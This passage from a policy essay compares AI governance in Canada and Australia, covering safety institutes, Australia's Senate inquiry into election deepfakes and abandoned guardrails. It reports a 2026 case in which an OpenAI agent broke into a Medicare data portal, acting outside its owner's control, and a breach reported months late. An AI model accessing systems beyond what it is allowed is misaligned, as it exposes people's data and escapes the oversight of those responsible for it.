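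Political interest has grown since. The Network for Strategic Analysis, a group of Canadian security researchers, reports that more than thirty MPs and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority. It also argues that Canada should plan for AGI even if it won't build it, because a country that can't control the technology's development has all the more reason to influence the rules while it still can.

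This argument is persuasive about treaties. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise want countries outside the leading group to prepare agreements that the United States and China could join later. The argument is less persuasive about domestic protection, where Canada has moved slowly. The government launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its proposed AI law died two months later, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. As a result, Canada had no equivalent of the EU's code when its officials considered what 2030 might look like.

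### Australia's Senate inquiry

Few legislatures have given AI manipulation as clear a priority as the Australian Senate. In March 2024 it set up a committee on the adoption of AI, with terms of reference that included a separate item on threats to democracy from generative AI but none on loss of control over AI. In October the committee published an interim report on elections, about six weeks before its final report on the remaining topics.

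The Australian Electoral Commission told the committee that it had neither the legal powers nor the technical means to deal properly with AI fakes. A deepfake of a candidate could be lawful if it carried the authorisation statement that all election advertising needs.

The committee nevertheless recommended a gradual response. It wanted voluntary codes on marking AI content before the 2025 election, and a review of stricter options, including a ban on political deepfakes during campaigns, in time for the following election. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, thought this was far too slow. To make his point, he published deepfakes of the prime minister and the opposition leader announcing a ban on gambling advertisements. The committee was reasonably worried about rushing a law on political speech, but its timetable meant that Australia would hold the 2025 election under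 rules the committee had just heard were inadequate.

The committee also recommended that the government's planned "mandatory guardrails", a set of binding rules for high-risk AI, should apply to AI used in elections. This was one of its main proposals for protecting voters, but in December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails for all high-risk AI in favour of existing laws.

A week earlier, ministers had announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise regulators on new risks. Australia had promised one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The institute can study loss of control, but like its British counterpart it can't order a company to do anything.

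### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, as the article's headline indicates, the government was planning tougher measures.

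The breach was a small, real example of an AI system acting outside its owner's control. Nobody was trying to change what Australians believed, so a manipulation plan would not have covered it, and the Senate's work on deepfakes did not help. The breach also did not require anything like superintelligence. It strengthens the case for a duty to report incidents quickly, which the EU's code includes for companies that sign it.

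Election officials have an interest in that duty too. The electoral roll is also a government database, and an agent that got into it could expose names and addresses that others might use to send voters false instructions. Australia's 2025 election campaign lasted five weeks. If a company took as long to report a breach of the roll as OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach, the warning could arrive after the votes had been counted.
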